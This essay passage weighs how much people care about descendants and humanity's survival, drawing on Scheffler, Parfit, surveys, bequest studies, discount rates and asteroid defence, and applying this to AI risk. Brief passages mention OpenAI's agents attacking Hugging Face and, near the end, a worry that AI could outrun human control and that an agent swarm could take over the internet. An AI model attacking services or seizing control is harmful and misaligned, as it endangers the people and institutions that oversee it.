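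According to notes by the same blogger, *That I Should Die and Others Live* (2014), Niko Kolodny's comment on the fear of death starts from Scheffler's view that people fear death both because it deprives them of future goods and because it extinguishes them. Kolodny finds the second reason puzzling, because Scheffler also believes that people who never died could not lead lives full of value. It is odd to dread being extinguished if the alternative would be no better.

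In a review of the 2018 book, Greaves raises a more general problem with the first of Scheffler's four kinds of reasons to care about future generations, our interest in having worthwhile lives. The other three are our love of humanity, our attachment to things that would disappear with it, and a form of reciprocity, since future people depend on us and the value of our lives depends on them. If the first kind is self-interested, she thinks it would be grotesque to give it much weight, because we would be protecting the happiness of quadrillions of people to feel better about our own lives. If it isn't self-interested, it seems to rest on the other reasons or on the plain moral fact that future people matter.

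Greaves finds Scheffler's denial of the self-interested reading obscure. She also doubts that he has answered his own question, since telling people that they love humanity doesn't explain why they should. This is a serious objection if the aim is to justify concern for the future. It is a weaker objection to the descendants claim, which is only about what people care about. Greaves also grants that showing people they already care may motivate them. But Scheffler gives little reason for concern to someone who sincerely feels nothing for future people.

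In *Reasons of Meaning to Abhor the End of the Human Race*, Metz (2016) bases concern about human extinction on our attachment to humanity instead of our contribution to it. This concern would therefore extend to people whose work will leave nothing behind. For example, a retired gardener can dread human extinction without supposing that anyone in 2500 will benefit from the garden.

### Humanity as something to preserve

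There may also be a reason to preserve humanity that doesn't depend on how anyone feels. In *On the survival of humanity*, Frick (2017) compares two reasons for humanity to continue. One is that we should maximise the number of happy lives. The other, which he defends, is that humanity has final value, meaning it is valuable for its own sake. As Fanciullo explains, Frick likens humanity to great works of art, cultures and natural wonders, and thinks that anyone who properly appreciates such a thing will be disposed to ensure its survival.

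People who value a language in this way want to stop it dying out, but they needn't want as many speakers as possible. Similarly, the final value of humanity needn't double whenever the number of future people doubles. Frick's argument therefore gives a reason to prevent extinction without relying on astronomical numbers of lives. It doesn't establish how strong that reason is compared with, for example, the reason to save a million people now.

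Frick assumes that people who never exist are not harmed and have no claim to be created. Beard and Kaczmarek (2020), in *On the Wrongness of Human Extinction*, reply that nothing in his moral theory rules out such claims. If they are right, the loss of future lives is a reason against extinction in addition to the final value of humanity.

Frick also leaves open what counts as the survival of humanity, according to *‘Humanity’*, a paper on the meaning of the word. The answer could matter if AI systems replaced people but carried on some of their culture. Scheffler thinks a new species of nonhuman persons might be some consolation, but he doubts it would seem as good as our own survival.

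### Parfit's three outcomes

In a world of 8 billion people, the war in Parfit's comparison that kills 99% of humanity would kill 7.92 billion, and extinction would kill another 80 million. The Future of Life Institute notes that Parfit thought those last 80 million deaths would make the greater difference, though he predicted that most people would disagree.

If, as Parfit thought, the step from a war that kills 99% of people to extinction is worse than the step from peace to that war, extinction must be more than twice as bad as the war. Preventing one percentage point of extinction risk would then be worth more than preventing 158 million deaths, compared with 80 million if only deaths counted. Parfit's view implies a still higher figure, because he thought the step to extinction was far worse.

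But the ranking still needs an explanation. Mogensen points out in *Philosophical Considerations Relevant to Valuing Continued Human Survival* that billions of people will die even if humanity survives, many of them horribly and too young. The difference survival makes is that others will live after them. This could matter because of the number of future lives, the value of humanity itself or our dependence on later generations.

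These explanations differ on how bad the war would be if the population never recovered. Suppose each later generation had only 80 million people, but still had art, science and families. Humanity would have lost 99% of its future lives but much less of what Frick and Scheffler want to preserve.

### Imagined reactions as evidence

Scheffler admits that guesses about how we would react to such strange events are unreliable and can't be verified. He also speaks only for people who share his attitudes, and mainly for those who don't believe in personal survival after death. James's novel isn't an independent test of his guesses, because she wrote it to be believable to people who react as he does.

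A thought experiment can refute a general claim. One reader who sincerely cares about the asteroid is a counterexample to the claim that nothing after a person's death can matter to that person. Thought experiments can also separate causes that usually occur together, as in the infertile world, where humanity ends but nobody dies early. But they can't show how many people share a reaction or what those people would give up to act on it, and even a reaction that everyone shared could be mistaken.

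### A grandmother and two grandchildren

A more ordinary case doesn't depend on predicting whether people would despair. Suppose a grandmother has 8 years left to live and her two grandchildren have 75 each. The measure from the opening example, which halves a 2% risk spread over 30 years, would add about four days to her life expectancy and about seven months to each grandchild's.

Together, the grandchildren gain about 112 times as much as she does. If she gives each of them 1% of the weight she gives herself, their combined stake in the measure slightly exceeds hers. She gives a grandchild at least that much weight if she would give up one day of her life so that the grandchild could live three months longer. At a weight of 10%, their combined stake is about eleven times hers.

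About five of the seven months that each grandchild gains come from preventing catastrophes after the grandmother has died. If she ignored those five months, she would ignore most of the measure's benefit to the two children.

The 1% figure depends on the timing of the risk but not on its size. If the risk were 0.2% instead of 2%, all three people would gain a tenth as much, and the ratio between their gains would be the same. But if the whole danger fell within her last 8 years, she would have to give each grandchild a weight of nearly 3% before their stake equalled hers. If the danger began only after her death, any weight above zero would be enough. If a measure works by delaying AI, her interest in an early launch of life-extending AI could still outweigh all this.

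### How far concern for descendants reaches

Most people probably care less about each descendant in later generations, but those generations also contain more descendants. Suppose everyone has two children, and a woman gives each child half the weight she gives herself, each grandchild a quarter, and so on. The number of her descendants doubles with each generation while the weight on each one halves, so each generation as a whole counts as much as her own life.

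The doubling has to stop when her descendants include everyone. In a constant population of 8 billion, that would take at least 33 generations, or about 1,000 years. After that, her total concern for each generation would be half that for the one before. All her descendants would together count for about 34 lives. If each person counted a third as much as someone in the previous generation, the total would be only two. Either figure can make her family's future more important to her than her own survival, but both are far smaller than the 10^14 lives in the longtermists' restricted estimate.

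In reality, it takes longer for a person's descendants to include everyone, because people tend to have children with others who live nearby. *Modelling the recent common ancestry of all living humans* (Rohde, Olson and Chang, 2004) accounts for this in computer models of past populations. In these models, an ancestor shared by everyone alive today lived only a few thousand years ago. The models also show that a few thousand years before that, each person was an ancestor of either everyone alive today or no one alive today.

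If populations keep mixing as they have, a woman living now will eventually be an ancestor of either everyone alive or no one alive. So she can't hope that her family line will last 10,000 years without caring whether humanity does. Settling distant planets could change this by keeping populations apart.

But being everyone's ancestor doesn't make the woman care about them all. By the time everyone is descended from her, her concern for each of them may have faded to almost nothing, and many of them will have inherited none of her DNA. She will also be just one of a vast number of ancestors they all share.

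Many people without children have other reasons to care about what happens after they die. Scheffler avoids making children central to his argument. He thinks people want the future to contain others who knew them, or at least communities and traditions they belonged to, so that the future feels less like a gathering of strangers. Childless people may also have nieces and nephews. If the descendants of a childless man's sister survive for long enough, everyone alive will eventually be descended from the parents he shared with her.

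Concern for one's own family and concern for humanity both give a person reason to prevent extinction, because no family would survive it. But they lead to different judgments about Parfit's 99% war. If each of the grandmother's two grandchildren had an independent 1% chance of surviving that war, the chance that at least one survived would be only about 2%. For someone who cares only about her own descendants, the war would be almost as bad as extinction, so most of the loss would come from going from peace to the war.

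## Surveys and experiments on concern for descendants and for humanity's survival

The grandmother's choice depends on how much she cares about her grandchildren. Surveys and experiments can show how many people care as much as she does, which a thought experiment can't, as long as they distinguish concern for one's own children from concern for future people in general and for humanity's survival. A father who would pay a lot for his daughter's safety may feel nothing for strangers in the year 2500, and someone who dreads the end of humanity may not care how many people live before then.

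### What parents would pay to protect their children

Economists have measured concern for children by asking people what they would pay to reduce a small risk of death to themselves or a child. In a large, nationally representative internet panel, Americans said they would pay more to protect their own child from fatal diseases and car crashes than to protect themselves or another adult. Their answers imply a value of $6–10 million per statistical life for adults and $12–15 million for children.

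*Valuing Children's Fatality Risk Reductions* (Robinson, Raich and Hammitt, 2019) reviewed the studies that allow a comparison between the value of reducing children's risk of death and the value of reducing adults' risk. The value for children ranged from 0.6 to 2.9 times the value for adults, and most estimates were above 1.5.

These ratios are consistent with strong concern for children, though they may look low for parents who say they would die for them. A parent with 40 years left who cared equally about every year of both lives would pay about 1.9 times (75/40) as much to protect a child with 75 years left as to protect themselves. The grandmother needed to give each grandchild only 1% of the weight she gave herself for their combined stake in safety to exceed hers. Nobody had to pay, so these parents may have exaggerated, but even if they exaggerated greatly, their concern for their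 children would be far above 1%.

If a parent of two would pay twice as much for each child's safety as for their own, a measure that protects all three equally should be worth five times as much to them as one that gives only the parent the same protection. But the surveys asked about living children, so they don't show how much people care about great-grandchildren they will never meet.

Having children may also change how much people value their own safety. *The effect of children on adult demands for health-risk reductions* found that among younger adults, parents would pay more than non-parents to reduce risks to their own health. The amount also depended on whether children would still be in the household when the illness occurred. Parents' apparent concern for their own survival may therefore partly be concern for the children who depend on them.

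That comparison doesn't show that becoming a parent makes people care more about long-run risks. People who choose to have children may already differ from those who don't, and the study's questions were about the adults' own health, not the distant future. A better test would be to ask people the same questions about long-run risks before and after their first child is born.

### Parfit's comparison put to the public

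Parfit predicted that most people would disagree with him about extinction. Schubert, Caviola and Faber tested this in *The Psychology of Existential Risk* (2019) with three outcomes: no catastrophe, a catastrophe that immediately kills 80% of the world's population, and one that kills everyone. They used 80% instead of Parfit's 99% to make recovery more plausible. Participants who ranked no catastrophe best and extinction worst then chose which step was worse, from no catastrophe to 80% dead or from 80% to 100% dead. The researchers describe those who chose the second step as finding extinction "uniquely bad".

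They ran the test with 1,251 people in Britain, 855 in the United States, 196 Oxford students, and 71 people who considered reducing existential risk the most important cause. Each participant saw only one version of the question. The table shows the share who found extinction uniquely bad.

| Version of the question | British public | American public | Oxford students | People focused on existential risk |
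|---|---|---|---|---|
| Basic version | 23% | 19% | 37% | 86% |
| Zebras die instead of people | 44% | 35% | not asked | not asked |
| People become sterile instead of dying | 47% | 29% | not asked | not asked |
| Reminder to consider the long term | 50% | 39% | not asked | not asked |
| Very long and good future if humanity survives | 77% | 67% | 77% | 95% |

These percentages exclude participants who gave a different ranking at the start. Among all British participants who saw each version, the figures are 19%, 39% and 67%, rather than 23%, 50% and 77%.

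In a world of 8 billion people, the first step in the basic version kills 6.4 billion and the second kills the other 1.6 billion. To find the second step worse, a person must think that losing humanity's future is worse than 4.8 billion deaths. Someone who thought it as bad as 2 billion deaths would care about it a great deal but would still choose the first step, as 77% of Britons did. The answers therefore show how many people care about humanity's future more than about most of the people now alive, but not how many care about it at all.

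The reminder told participants that survivors of a catastrophe could recover and have a long future, while extinction would leave no future. Hardly anyone can have found this surprising, so many of the additional 27% of Britons who found extinction uniquely bad probably already cared about the long term but hadn't been thinking about it. This partly supports the claim that people already care, but it also means that their concern might not affect a decision unless somebody raised the subject. The reminder might also have pushed some people towards the answer it seemed to favour, because it mentioned the long-term consequences and not the billions of deaths.

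The version with a good future changed the facts of the scenario as well as drawing attention to them. It described a world without war, crime or sadness, which humanity would eventually reach even after losing 80% of its people. In a separate survey of 183 Americans, Schubert and colleagues found that people expected the future to be only about as good as the present. The 77% result therefore shows that most people would value such a future if they were sure of it, but it doesn't show that they value the future they expect.

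Nobody dies in the sterility version, so it is the closest test of Scheffler's infertile world. Most participants in both countries still thought the first step was worse. They may have been thinking of the billions of people who would lose the chance to have children, a loss to people alive today. Schubert and colleagues also could not rule out chance as the reason the American result differed from that of the basic version.

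### Extinction compared with other public goals

In the survey of 183 Americans, 78% called human extinction bad. Participants also tended to think preventing it deserved funding more than other areas of government, such as education and health care. Later surveys suggest that this preference depends heavily on how researchers ask about it.

In *Lay beliefs about the badness, likelihood, and importance of human extinction* (2026), Coleman, Caviola and colleagues surveyed 185 Americans in 2022, 143 people in China in 2023 and another 251 Americans in 2024. In each group, 66% to 70% said that human extinction within about a century would be bad, 6% to 9% said it would be good, and the rest said neither.

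The reasons Americans endorsed most for thinking extinction would be bad were the loss of all human progress, the failure of a duty to protect future generations, and the pain of the people who died. These correspond roughly to concern for humanity, for future people, and for people alive at the time, so one person can easily hold all three.

When Coleman and colleagues asked about extinction by itself, 63% of the Americans agreed that reducing the risk should be "the very highest priority of governments and society in general". The median participant thought the world spent 2% of its income on this and should spend 11%, more than the average optimum of 8.1% of GDP in Jones's simulations. Participants didn't have to say what the world should give up to fund this.

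In the 2024 survey, Americans on average ranked preventing extinction sixth out of eight goals, below health care, poverty, education, homelessness, and law and order, but above transport and car crashes. Its rankings varied more than they would have if everyone had placed it at random, because many people put it near the top and many others near the bottom.

The median estimate of the probability of extinction this century was 5% in the United States and 15% in China, so people don't seem to rank extinction low because they think it very unlikely. The median American said extinction would have to be 30% likely to become the very highest priority, and the median Chinese participant said 40%. These answers don't mean that people would ignore a 2% risk, because being the highest priority is a much stricter standard than being worth some money.

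Coleman and colleagues also tried to change people's priorities in an experiment with 1,000 Americans. Half of the participants first said how likely the death of everyone in a city of one million would have to be before preventing it became the top priority. Answering this question first lowered their median threshold for human extinction from 20% to 9.5%, presumably because extinction would kill thousands of times as many people. But it had no significant effect on how they ranked preventing extinction against health care, education and other goals.

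In another experiment, with 568 Americans, some participants spent 10 to 15 minutes learning to multiply probabilities by consequences, and most passed a test on it. The training did not change their priorities either, but it lowered their median estimate of the chance of extinction from 12% to 5%.

The two experiments used almost the same question about priorities, with a scale from −3 (strongly prefer the other goals) to +3 (strongly prefer preventing extinction). The control groups averaged about +0.5 in the first experiment and −0.7 in the second. Small differences in the wording or the preceding questions may have reversed the average preference. This reversal makes it hard to tell what people's priorities are, even if they are fairly fixed, as Coleman and colleagues suggest they may be.

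These results limit what the expected-value argument can achieve in a democracy. People can accept that extinction is fairly likely and learn how expected value works, yet still want the government to put hospitals first. Coleman and colleagues suggest people may care more about relieving suffering now, but the studies didn't examine this closely.

AI was one example of a possible cause in these experiments, alongside nuclear war, asteroids and engineered pandemics. 80,000 Hours' *The public is more concerned about AI causing extinction than we thought* reports that Americans' ideas about how humanity could end also include an act of God, infertility and an alien invasion. A person who tells a pollster that AI might cause extinction may be afraid for themselves, for their children or for humanity, and the pollster can't tell which from that answer alone. Coleman and colleagues finished their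 surveys in March 2024, more than two years before OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face, so public priorities may have changed since.

### More happy people or a longer history

Longtermists who count possible lives must hold that creating a happy person is good. Many philosophers find this counterintuitive, but most other people apparently don't. In nine experiments with 5,776 participants, *Population ethical intuitions* (Caviola, Althaus and colleagues, 2022) found that people thought it good to create happy people and bad to create unhappy ones.

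They also describe a 2019 study by the economist Dean Spears, who asked people about a couple deciding whether to have another child. Nearly 75% thought both a life full of happiness and a life full of suffering would be morally relevant to the decision. Only 15% thought suffering mattered and happiness didn't, which is what a common person-affecting view implies.

However, support for creating happy people may be weak. When Schubert and colleagues asked 183 Americans whether a new happy person makes the world better, the average answer was 4.45 on a scale from 1 to 7, slightly above the midpoint. People can also believe that a happy life would be good without being willing to pay for it to happen.

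Participants gave more weight to suffering than to happiness. In a pilot study, 172 people said how many happy people a new world would need before they would create it, if it also contained 10 people who generally suffered. The median answer was 1,000, so about 99% of the population would have to be happy. The imbalance was smaller in the main experiments, but someone who gives suffering more weight might not want humanity to have a long future unless that future was very good.

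Participants in the experiments also made some strange judgements, such as that adding suffering people to an already miserable world was better if the newcomers suffered less than the average. When Caviola and colleagues asked participants to reflect, more of them favoured the population with more total happiness. So first reactions to such unfamiliar questions are poor evidence of what people would think after careful consideration.

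People may want humanity to last for reasons that have little to do with the number of happy lives. In *Preferences for the long-term continuation of humanity*, Coleman, Caviola and colleagues found that participants preferred a small population that lasted a long time to a larger one that died out sooner. In their example, the small population has one million people at a time for 300,000 years. A population of one billion would live the same total number of years in only 300 years, so a person who cared only about total well-being would have no reason to prefer the smaller population. This preference fits Frick's view that humanity is worth preserving for its own sake.

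### Legal protection for the far future

Concern for future people looks much stronger when people don't have to rank it against anything else. Eric Martínez and Christoph Winter describe two surveys in *Is Legal Longtermism Common Sense?* (Verfassungsblog, 2022). One surveyed more than 500 legal academics at leading universities in the English-speaking world, and the other surveyed more than 1,000 American adults. Participants rated from 0 to 100 how much their country's legal system protects various groups and how much it should.

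Both surveys found that people wanted the law to give people in the far future two and a half to three times as much protection as they thought it does now. That is about as much protection as participants thought living people already have. The gap between perceived and desired protection was larger for people in the far future than for any other group, including animals and foreigners. Martínez and Winter found the same pattern among liberals and conservatives.

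Martínez and Winter call this a "democratic mandate", which goes well beyond their evidence. Participants could give every group a high score without giving anything up, and a voter who wants more protection for the far future may want cheaper petrol even more. The surveys are still evidence against the claim that ordinary people think future generations deserve no protection.

Most of the legal academics also thought that such protection could work, with 74.5% agreeing that the law can predictably and feasibly influence the world at least 100 years from now. For at least 1,000 years from now, 40.9% agreed.

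### Leaving enough for the next group

An experiment can give people a reason not to care about the future by making them give something up to protect it. For *Cooperating with the future*, Hauser, Rand and colleagues recruited Americans on Amazon's online labour market to play a game in groups of five. Each group, or "generation", received a pool of 100 units, and each player could take up to 20. If the group took 50 units or fewer, the pool refilled for the next group. If it took more, all later groups got nothing. After each generation there was an 80% chance of another.

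Players could earn a bonus of up to a dollar, and leaving enough for the next group meant giving up about half of it. A selfish player would take all 20 units, because restraint benefited only strangers who played later.

Most players (68%) took 10 units or fewer. Even so, only 4 of the 18 pools that went on to a second generation were still full, and by the fourth generation every pool was empty. One or two greedy players usually pushed the group's total too high.

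Hauser and colleagues then let each group vote. Every player proposed an amount, and all five received the median proposal. Under this rule, all 20 pools lasted for as long as their games continued.

Voting helped partly because a majority could overrule the greedy players. Suppose cooperators take exactly 10 units, everyone else takes 20, and 68% of players are cooperators. Without voting, a group preserves the pool only if all five players cooperate, and the probability of that is about 15% (0.68^5). With voting, three cooperators are enough, which raises the probability to 81%.

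Voting also raised the share of cooperators, to 88%, perhaps because players no longer had to worry that someone else would waste their sacrifice. In the same calculation, this increase raises the chance of preserving the pool to nearly 99%.

However, the vote had to bind everyone to protect the pool. In another version, the median vote of three players bound only those three, and the other two could take as much as they liked. When Hauser and colleagues used the players' decisions to simulate 15 generations, only 1.5% of the pools survived in this version, compared with 84% when the vote bound all five players.

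This is evidence of concern for strangers who come later, not for descendants. The "next generation" was a group of online workers who were already alive, and the stakes were tiny. But the game shows why a society can neglect its future even if most of its members care about it. Measures against AI risk face a similar problem if a few developers can ignore a restriction that most people support.

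In a climate game described by Hurlstone, Price and colleagues in *Activating the legacy motive mitigates intergenerational discounting in the climate game*, players cooperated well when they received the benefits themselves, but not when the benefits went to future generations. Cooperation recovered when the experimenters made players think about death, feel powerful or consider what earlier generations had done for them.

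### Writing about one's legacy

Some people may protect the future because they want to be remembered well. In *How Will I Be Remembered?*, Zaval, Markowitz and Weber (2015) asked 245 Americans how much they cared about leaving a positive legacy. The quarter who cared most pledged an average of $3.41 from a possible $10 prize to an environmental charity, compared with $1.75 for the quarter who cared least. People with stronger legacy motives also intended to do more for the environment, even after the researchers accounted for whether participants had children.

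In a second study of 312 Americans, about half wrote a short essay on what they wanted future generations to remember them for. They then pledged an average of $3.34, compared with $2.31 for people who wrote nothing. Writing the essay also increased their belief in climate change and their intention to act on it.

The pledges cost very little. In the first study only one participant won the $10, so pledging $1 cost each person about 0.4 cents on average. The comparison group didn't write an essay, so an essay on another uplifting subject might have had the same effect. Zaval and colleagues measured the results within minutes, and they had only weak evidence that a stronger wish for a legacy caused the extra donations.

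A later study, *Responsibility to future generations*, tested the legacy essay against four other prompts. It reports that all five increased people's sense of responsibility and their intention to help the environment, though the effects were mostly small. The essay increased support for climate policy, but only a letter to someone in the future increased donations.

The letter was also one of the methods in *Addressing climate change with behavioral science*, an experiment in 63 countries. Participants imagined a child now under 5 who would read their letter in about 2055, as a 30-year-old with a family. In the letter, they described what they had done to leave that family a habitable planet. People can care about a reader that close in time much more easily than about someone born 1,000 years from now.

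People who want a good reputation after their deaths have a reason to prevent extinction, since extinction would leave nobody to remember them. But this motive can also lead them to choose a monument over a safety measure, because if the measure prevents an AI catastrophe, nobody may ever know it did.

### Online volunteers and real decision-makers

Most of these studies recruited Americans or Britons who answer questions online for small payments. The Chinese survey is a useful exception, but it had only 143 participants after Coleman and colleagues removed 59 who failed an attention check. People in poorer countries, where families often depend more on their children in old age, might answer differently.

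Company executives and government officials will make many of the important decisions about AI, but hardly any of this research has studied people like them. They probably love their children as much as other people do, so the findings about parents should apply to them fairly well. The findings about future generations and humanity's survival are less certain to apply, because answers varied so much between groups. In the basic version of Parfit's comparison, 28 people focused on existential risk gave the expected ranking, and 24 of them found extinction uniquely bad, compared with fewer than a quarter of the British and American public.

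A decision-maker's choices also reflect the pressures of the job. Kniesner, in *Is a Child's Life Twice as Valuable as an Adult's?*, describes how the US Consumer Product Safety Commission put a value on children's lives when it proposed a safety standard for window-blind cords, which caused an estimated nine deaths a year. He thinks the agency changed its valuation method to make the rule look better. If he is right, even when officials give children's lives more weight, their decision may not show how much they care about children.

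## Observed behaviour: what people and governments do for those who outlive them

How people save, vote and govern is a more demanding test of the descendants claim than surveys are, because real money and power are involved. But this behaviour is also harder to interpret, because it depends on people's beliefs and what they stand to gain, as well as on whom they care about.

### How many decision-makers have children

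Most older adults are parents. The US Census Bureau found that in 2018 about one in six Americans aged 55 or over had no children. Politicians may be less likely to have children. When the political scientists Rosie Campbell and Sarah Childs surveyed British members of parliament in 2013, 28% of the men and 45% of the women said they had none. In 2017, none of the leaders of France, Germany, Britain and the Netherlands had biological children.

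Several of the people with the most influence over AI have children. Donald Trump has five and Xi Jinping has a daughter. Sam Altman, who runs OpenAI, is a father, and so are Elon Musk and Mark Zuckerberg.

Having daughters can affect parents' decisions at work. The economist Ebonya Washington compared members of the US House of Representatives who had the same number of children, and reported in 2008 that those with more daughters voted more liberally, especially on reproductive rights. Henrik Cronqvist and Frank Yu found in 2017 that large American companies scored about 9% higher on a rating of social responsibility if their chief executive had a daughter. Since parents rarely choose a child's sex, earlier political views are unlikely to explain these differences. But both studies compared parents of daughters with parents of sons, and neither covered decisions about catastrophic risk.

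### Bequests and life insurance

People leave a great deal of money to their families, though not always on purpose. Nobody knows how long they will live, so even a retired person with no interest in their heirs would keep some savings in case they reached 95 or needed expensive care. If they die at 80, someone inherits what is left, which economists call an accidental bequest. An intended bequest comes from a bequest motive, the wish to leave something to others when one dies.

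Michael Hurd tried to separate deliberate bequests from accidental ones by following retired Americans with and without children over ten years. If parents were saving to leave an inheritance, they would have spent their savings more slowly than childless people, but Hurd reported in 1987 that they didn't. Two years later, he modelled how retired people spend as their chance of dying rises, and concluded that most bequests are accidental.

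Hurd's comparison assumes that childless people have nobody to leave money to. Wojciech Kopczuk and Joseph Lupton dropped this assumption in 2007 and used people's spending to estimate who had a bequest motive. About three-quarters of elderly single Americans seemed to have one, and it led them to spend about a quarter less on themselves. Kopczuk and Lupton estimated that, out of every $100 of their wealth, elderly single people would spend about $20 before death and leave about $80 to others, roughly half of it because of a bequest motive and the rest by accident.

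The two results can both be right if childless people also save for nieces, friends or charities. In that case, many people want to leave bequests, but not always out of concern for descendants.

An intended bequest can also be selfish. In 1985, Douglas Bernheim, Andrei Shleifer and Lawrence Summers proposed that parents use the prospect of an inheritance to get attention from their children. A parent who cared only about that attention would lose nothing by promising money they could not use after death. The threat to disinherit a child works only if someone else could plausibly inherit, so it should work best in families with at least two children. In American data, adult children in such families visited and phoned more if their parents had more wealth to leave. Children without siblings did not, and pension wealth, which nobody can inherit, had no such effect.

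Life insurance is harder to explain as an accident or a bribe. A term policy pays out only if the buyer dies within a fixed period, so the buyer can never enjoy the money. About half of American adults have some life insurance, although employers provide part of it automatically. An American man of 35 has roughly a 2% to 3% chance of dying within ten years. A father who buys a ten-year policy at that age pays to protect his family against an event about as unlikely as an AI catastrophe is in many forecasts.

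Even so, the policy protects a spouse and children he already knows. Neither insurance nor bequests provide much evidence of concern beyond grandchildren.

### Homes with very long leases

Some British and Singaporean homes come with a lease of 99 to 999 years, while others are freeholds, which the buyer owns forever. A 100-year lease gives the buyer everything a freehold does except the use of the home after those 100 years. If buyers gave no weight to anything that far in the future, the two would sell for the same price.

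Giglio, Maggiori and Stroebel (2015) found in *Very Long-Run Discount Rates* that 100-year leaseholds sold for over 10% less than similar freeholds. A follow-up by Giglio, Maggiori and colleagues, *Climate Change and Long-Run Discount Rates*, put the discount rate for housing at 2.6% a year for horizons beyond 100 years.

If rents grow at a rate g and buyers discount future rent at a rate r, the share of a freehold's value that comes after T years is

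e^(−(r − g)T)

If rents grow by 0.7% a year after inflation, a 100-year leasehold is worth 15% less than a freehold at a discount rate of 2.6%, 1.4% less at 5%, and 0.2% less at 7%. A gap of more than 10% therefore suggests that buyers are much more patient than many economic models assume.

But buyers who pay more for a freehold may not be thinking of their heirs. A childless buyer of 70 would also pay more, because the next buyer will. That buyer can expect the same from the one after, so a chain of self-interested owners can keep the price up even if none of them cares who lives there in 2150.

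Resale also explains why people can look after houses better than they look after the world. An owner who repairs a roof can sell the benefit to a buyer who will outlive them, but someone who makes AI safer has no way to sell that benefit to people living in 2150.

The housing evidence has also weakened. Silva and Szumilo (2026), in *Rates of discount past*, repeated the British analysis with public records. They found the same basic link between shorter leases and lower prices, but it vanished when they accounted for the original length of the lease or compared homes in the same building. Homes with shorter leases may therefore be cheaper for reasons unrelated to the distant future, so the 2.6% is a weak basis for any claim about how people value it.

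### Voters and disaster preparedness

Healy and Malhotra (2009), in *Myopic Voters and Natural Disaster Policy*, compared government spending on disaster relief and preparedness with American election results. Voters rewarded the president's party for relief but not for preparedness, although Healy and Malhotra estimate that $1 spent on preparedness prevents about $15 of future damage. Politicians seem to have responded to this incentive. According to Stanford GSB's *Disaster Relief Helps the Incumbent*, federal spending on relief grew thirteenfold after 1988 while spending on preparedness stayed flat.

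Voters may value preparedness more than these election results suggest. The 2035 Initiative's *Voters care about disaster preparedness just as much as relief* summarises research by Anderson, DeLeo and Taylor (2022), who conclude that legislators underestimate public support for preparedness. Both findings can be true, because voters can approve of flood defences when asked and still not think of them on election day. A flood that never happened isn't in the news, and a relief cheque is much easier to notice.

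Disaster preparedness would mostly protect the voters themselves, and many of the disasters would come within a few years. Yet Americans in areas prone to fires or hurricanes are no more eager than others to pay for it. If voters neglect dangers to their own homes, a government's neglect of AI risk is poor evidence that its citizens don't care about their grandchildren.

### Official discount rates

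Governments put an explicit weight on the future when they choose a discount rate for cost-benefit analysis. HM Treasury's *Green Book supplementary guidance discounting* gives the standard British rate as 3.5% a year after inflation, falling to 3.0% for years 31 to 75 and 2.5% after that.

The 3.5% comes from a formula set out in *Findings and Recommendations Green Book Discount Rate Review*:

r = δ + μg + L

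Here δ is pure time preference, set at 0.5%. Consumption per person grows at a rate g of 2%, and μ, set at 1, measures how quickly the value of an extra pound falls as people get richer. The last term, L, is 1% and allows for disasters and upheavals that would wipe out a project's benefits. A constant risk of 1% a year compounds to a 33% chance over 40 years. That is far above most forecasts of AI catastrophe, though L also covers much less severe events, such as a new technology that makes a project obsolete.

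Only the 0.5% reflects impatience itself, so the British rate implies less indifference to later generations than it seems to. Since 2018 the Treasury has also limited these calculations to 125 years, which is a more serious problem for those generations. An appraisal made in 2026 excludes any benefit to someone in 2152.

American rates have changed more. The Biden administration replaced the old rates of 7% and 3% with 2% in 2023, but President Trump ordered a return to the earlier rules in 2025, according to EDGI's *Changes to EPA’s COBRA Tool Have Major Implications for Climate Policy*. The table shows what $1,000 of future benefit is worth today under each rule.

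| Discount rate | Benefit in 30 years | Benefit in 100 years |
|---|---|---|
| United States, 7% | $131 | $1.15 |
| United States, 3% | $412 | $52 |
| United States, 2% | $552 | $138 |
| Britain, 3.5% falling to 2.5% | $356 | $51 |

At a 7% discount rate, benefits 100 years away count for less than a hundredth of what they do at 2%. Americans' concern for their descendants surely didn't fall that much between 2023 and 2025. The 7% rate is based on what private investment earns, and officials can prefer it because they think a public project should do at least as well as the investment it displaces.

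The choice of discount rate still has practical effects. The engineering firm Michael Baker International (2026) told applicants for federal disaster-mitigation grants that the rate was back at 7%, and that their projects would need stronger and more immediate benefits. A flood wall that prevents $100,000 of damage every year for 50 years is worth about $3.1 million at 2%, but only $1.4 million at 7%.

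Britain may change its discount rate too. The economists Freeman and Groom completed an independent review for the Treasury in June, *Green Book Discount Rate Review* (2026), but their views are not government policy.

### Asteroid defence

Governments sometimes act on very small probabilities. In 1998, the US Congress asked NASA to find 90% of the near-Earth asteroids at least a kilometre wide, which are big enough to cause a global disaster. An asteroid of that size hits Earth about once every 500,000 years, so the chance of an impact within 40 years was about 1 in 12,500. That is less than a hundredth of the lowest 40-year estimates for AI in the forecasts above.

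NASA reached the goal by about 2011, and for much of that time the search cost only about $4 million a year. In 2005, Congress asked NASA to find 90% of asteroids at least 140 metres wide by 2020. NASA missed that deadline, having found fewer than half. It has since committed $1.2 billion to a space telescope for the search and plans to launch it by 2028. In 2022, NASA's DART mission, which cost about $325 million, crashed a spacecraft into a small asteroid to test whether the impact could change its path, and it did.

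Astronomers discovered a more specific threat, asteroid 2024 YR4, in December 2024. It was 40 to 90 metres wide, so it could have devastated a city but not civilisation. When the chance of an impact in December 2032 passed 1%, an international warning network alerted governments, and space agencies began to discuss their options. NASA's estimate peaked at 3.1% on 18 February 2025. Astronomers around the world tracked the asteroid and got emergency time on the James Webb Space Telescope. Within a week of the peak, new observations had brought the estimate close to zero.

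Nobody dismissed the 3% chance of impact on the grounds that the asteroid would probably miss. It was also reasonable that no one built a spacecraft to deflect it, because the possible impact was almost eight years away and better observations were only weeks away.

AI risk is much harder for governments to deal with than asteroid risk. Astronomers can calculate the chance of an impact from an asteroid's orbit, and different agencies get similar answers. Companies don't profit from making an impact more likely, and countries don't fall behind their rivals by looking for asteroids. The response to 2024 YR4 shows that officials can take a 3% probability seriously if the evidence is clear and acting on it costs little. The response doesn't show much about concern for descendants, since most people alive today expect to be alive in 2032.

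### The reasons AI leaders give

In 2025, American leaders who wanted AI to move faster talked mainly about winning. In February, Vice-President J. D. Vance told a summit in Paris that hand-wringing about safety would not win the AI future. In July, the White House titled its AI plan *Winning the Race*.

By September 2026, the heads of the leading companies were calling for slower AI development. Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, gives two reasons in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026), neither of which depends on what happens after his own lifetime. He thinks that AI has begun to speed up its own development and could outrun people's ability to control it. He also cites the attack on Hugging Face by OpenAI's agents, and worries that within 6 to 12 months a more capable swarm with similar goals could take over the whole internet.

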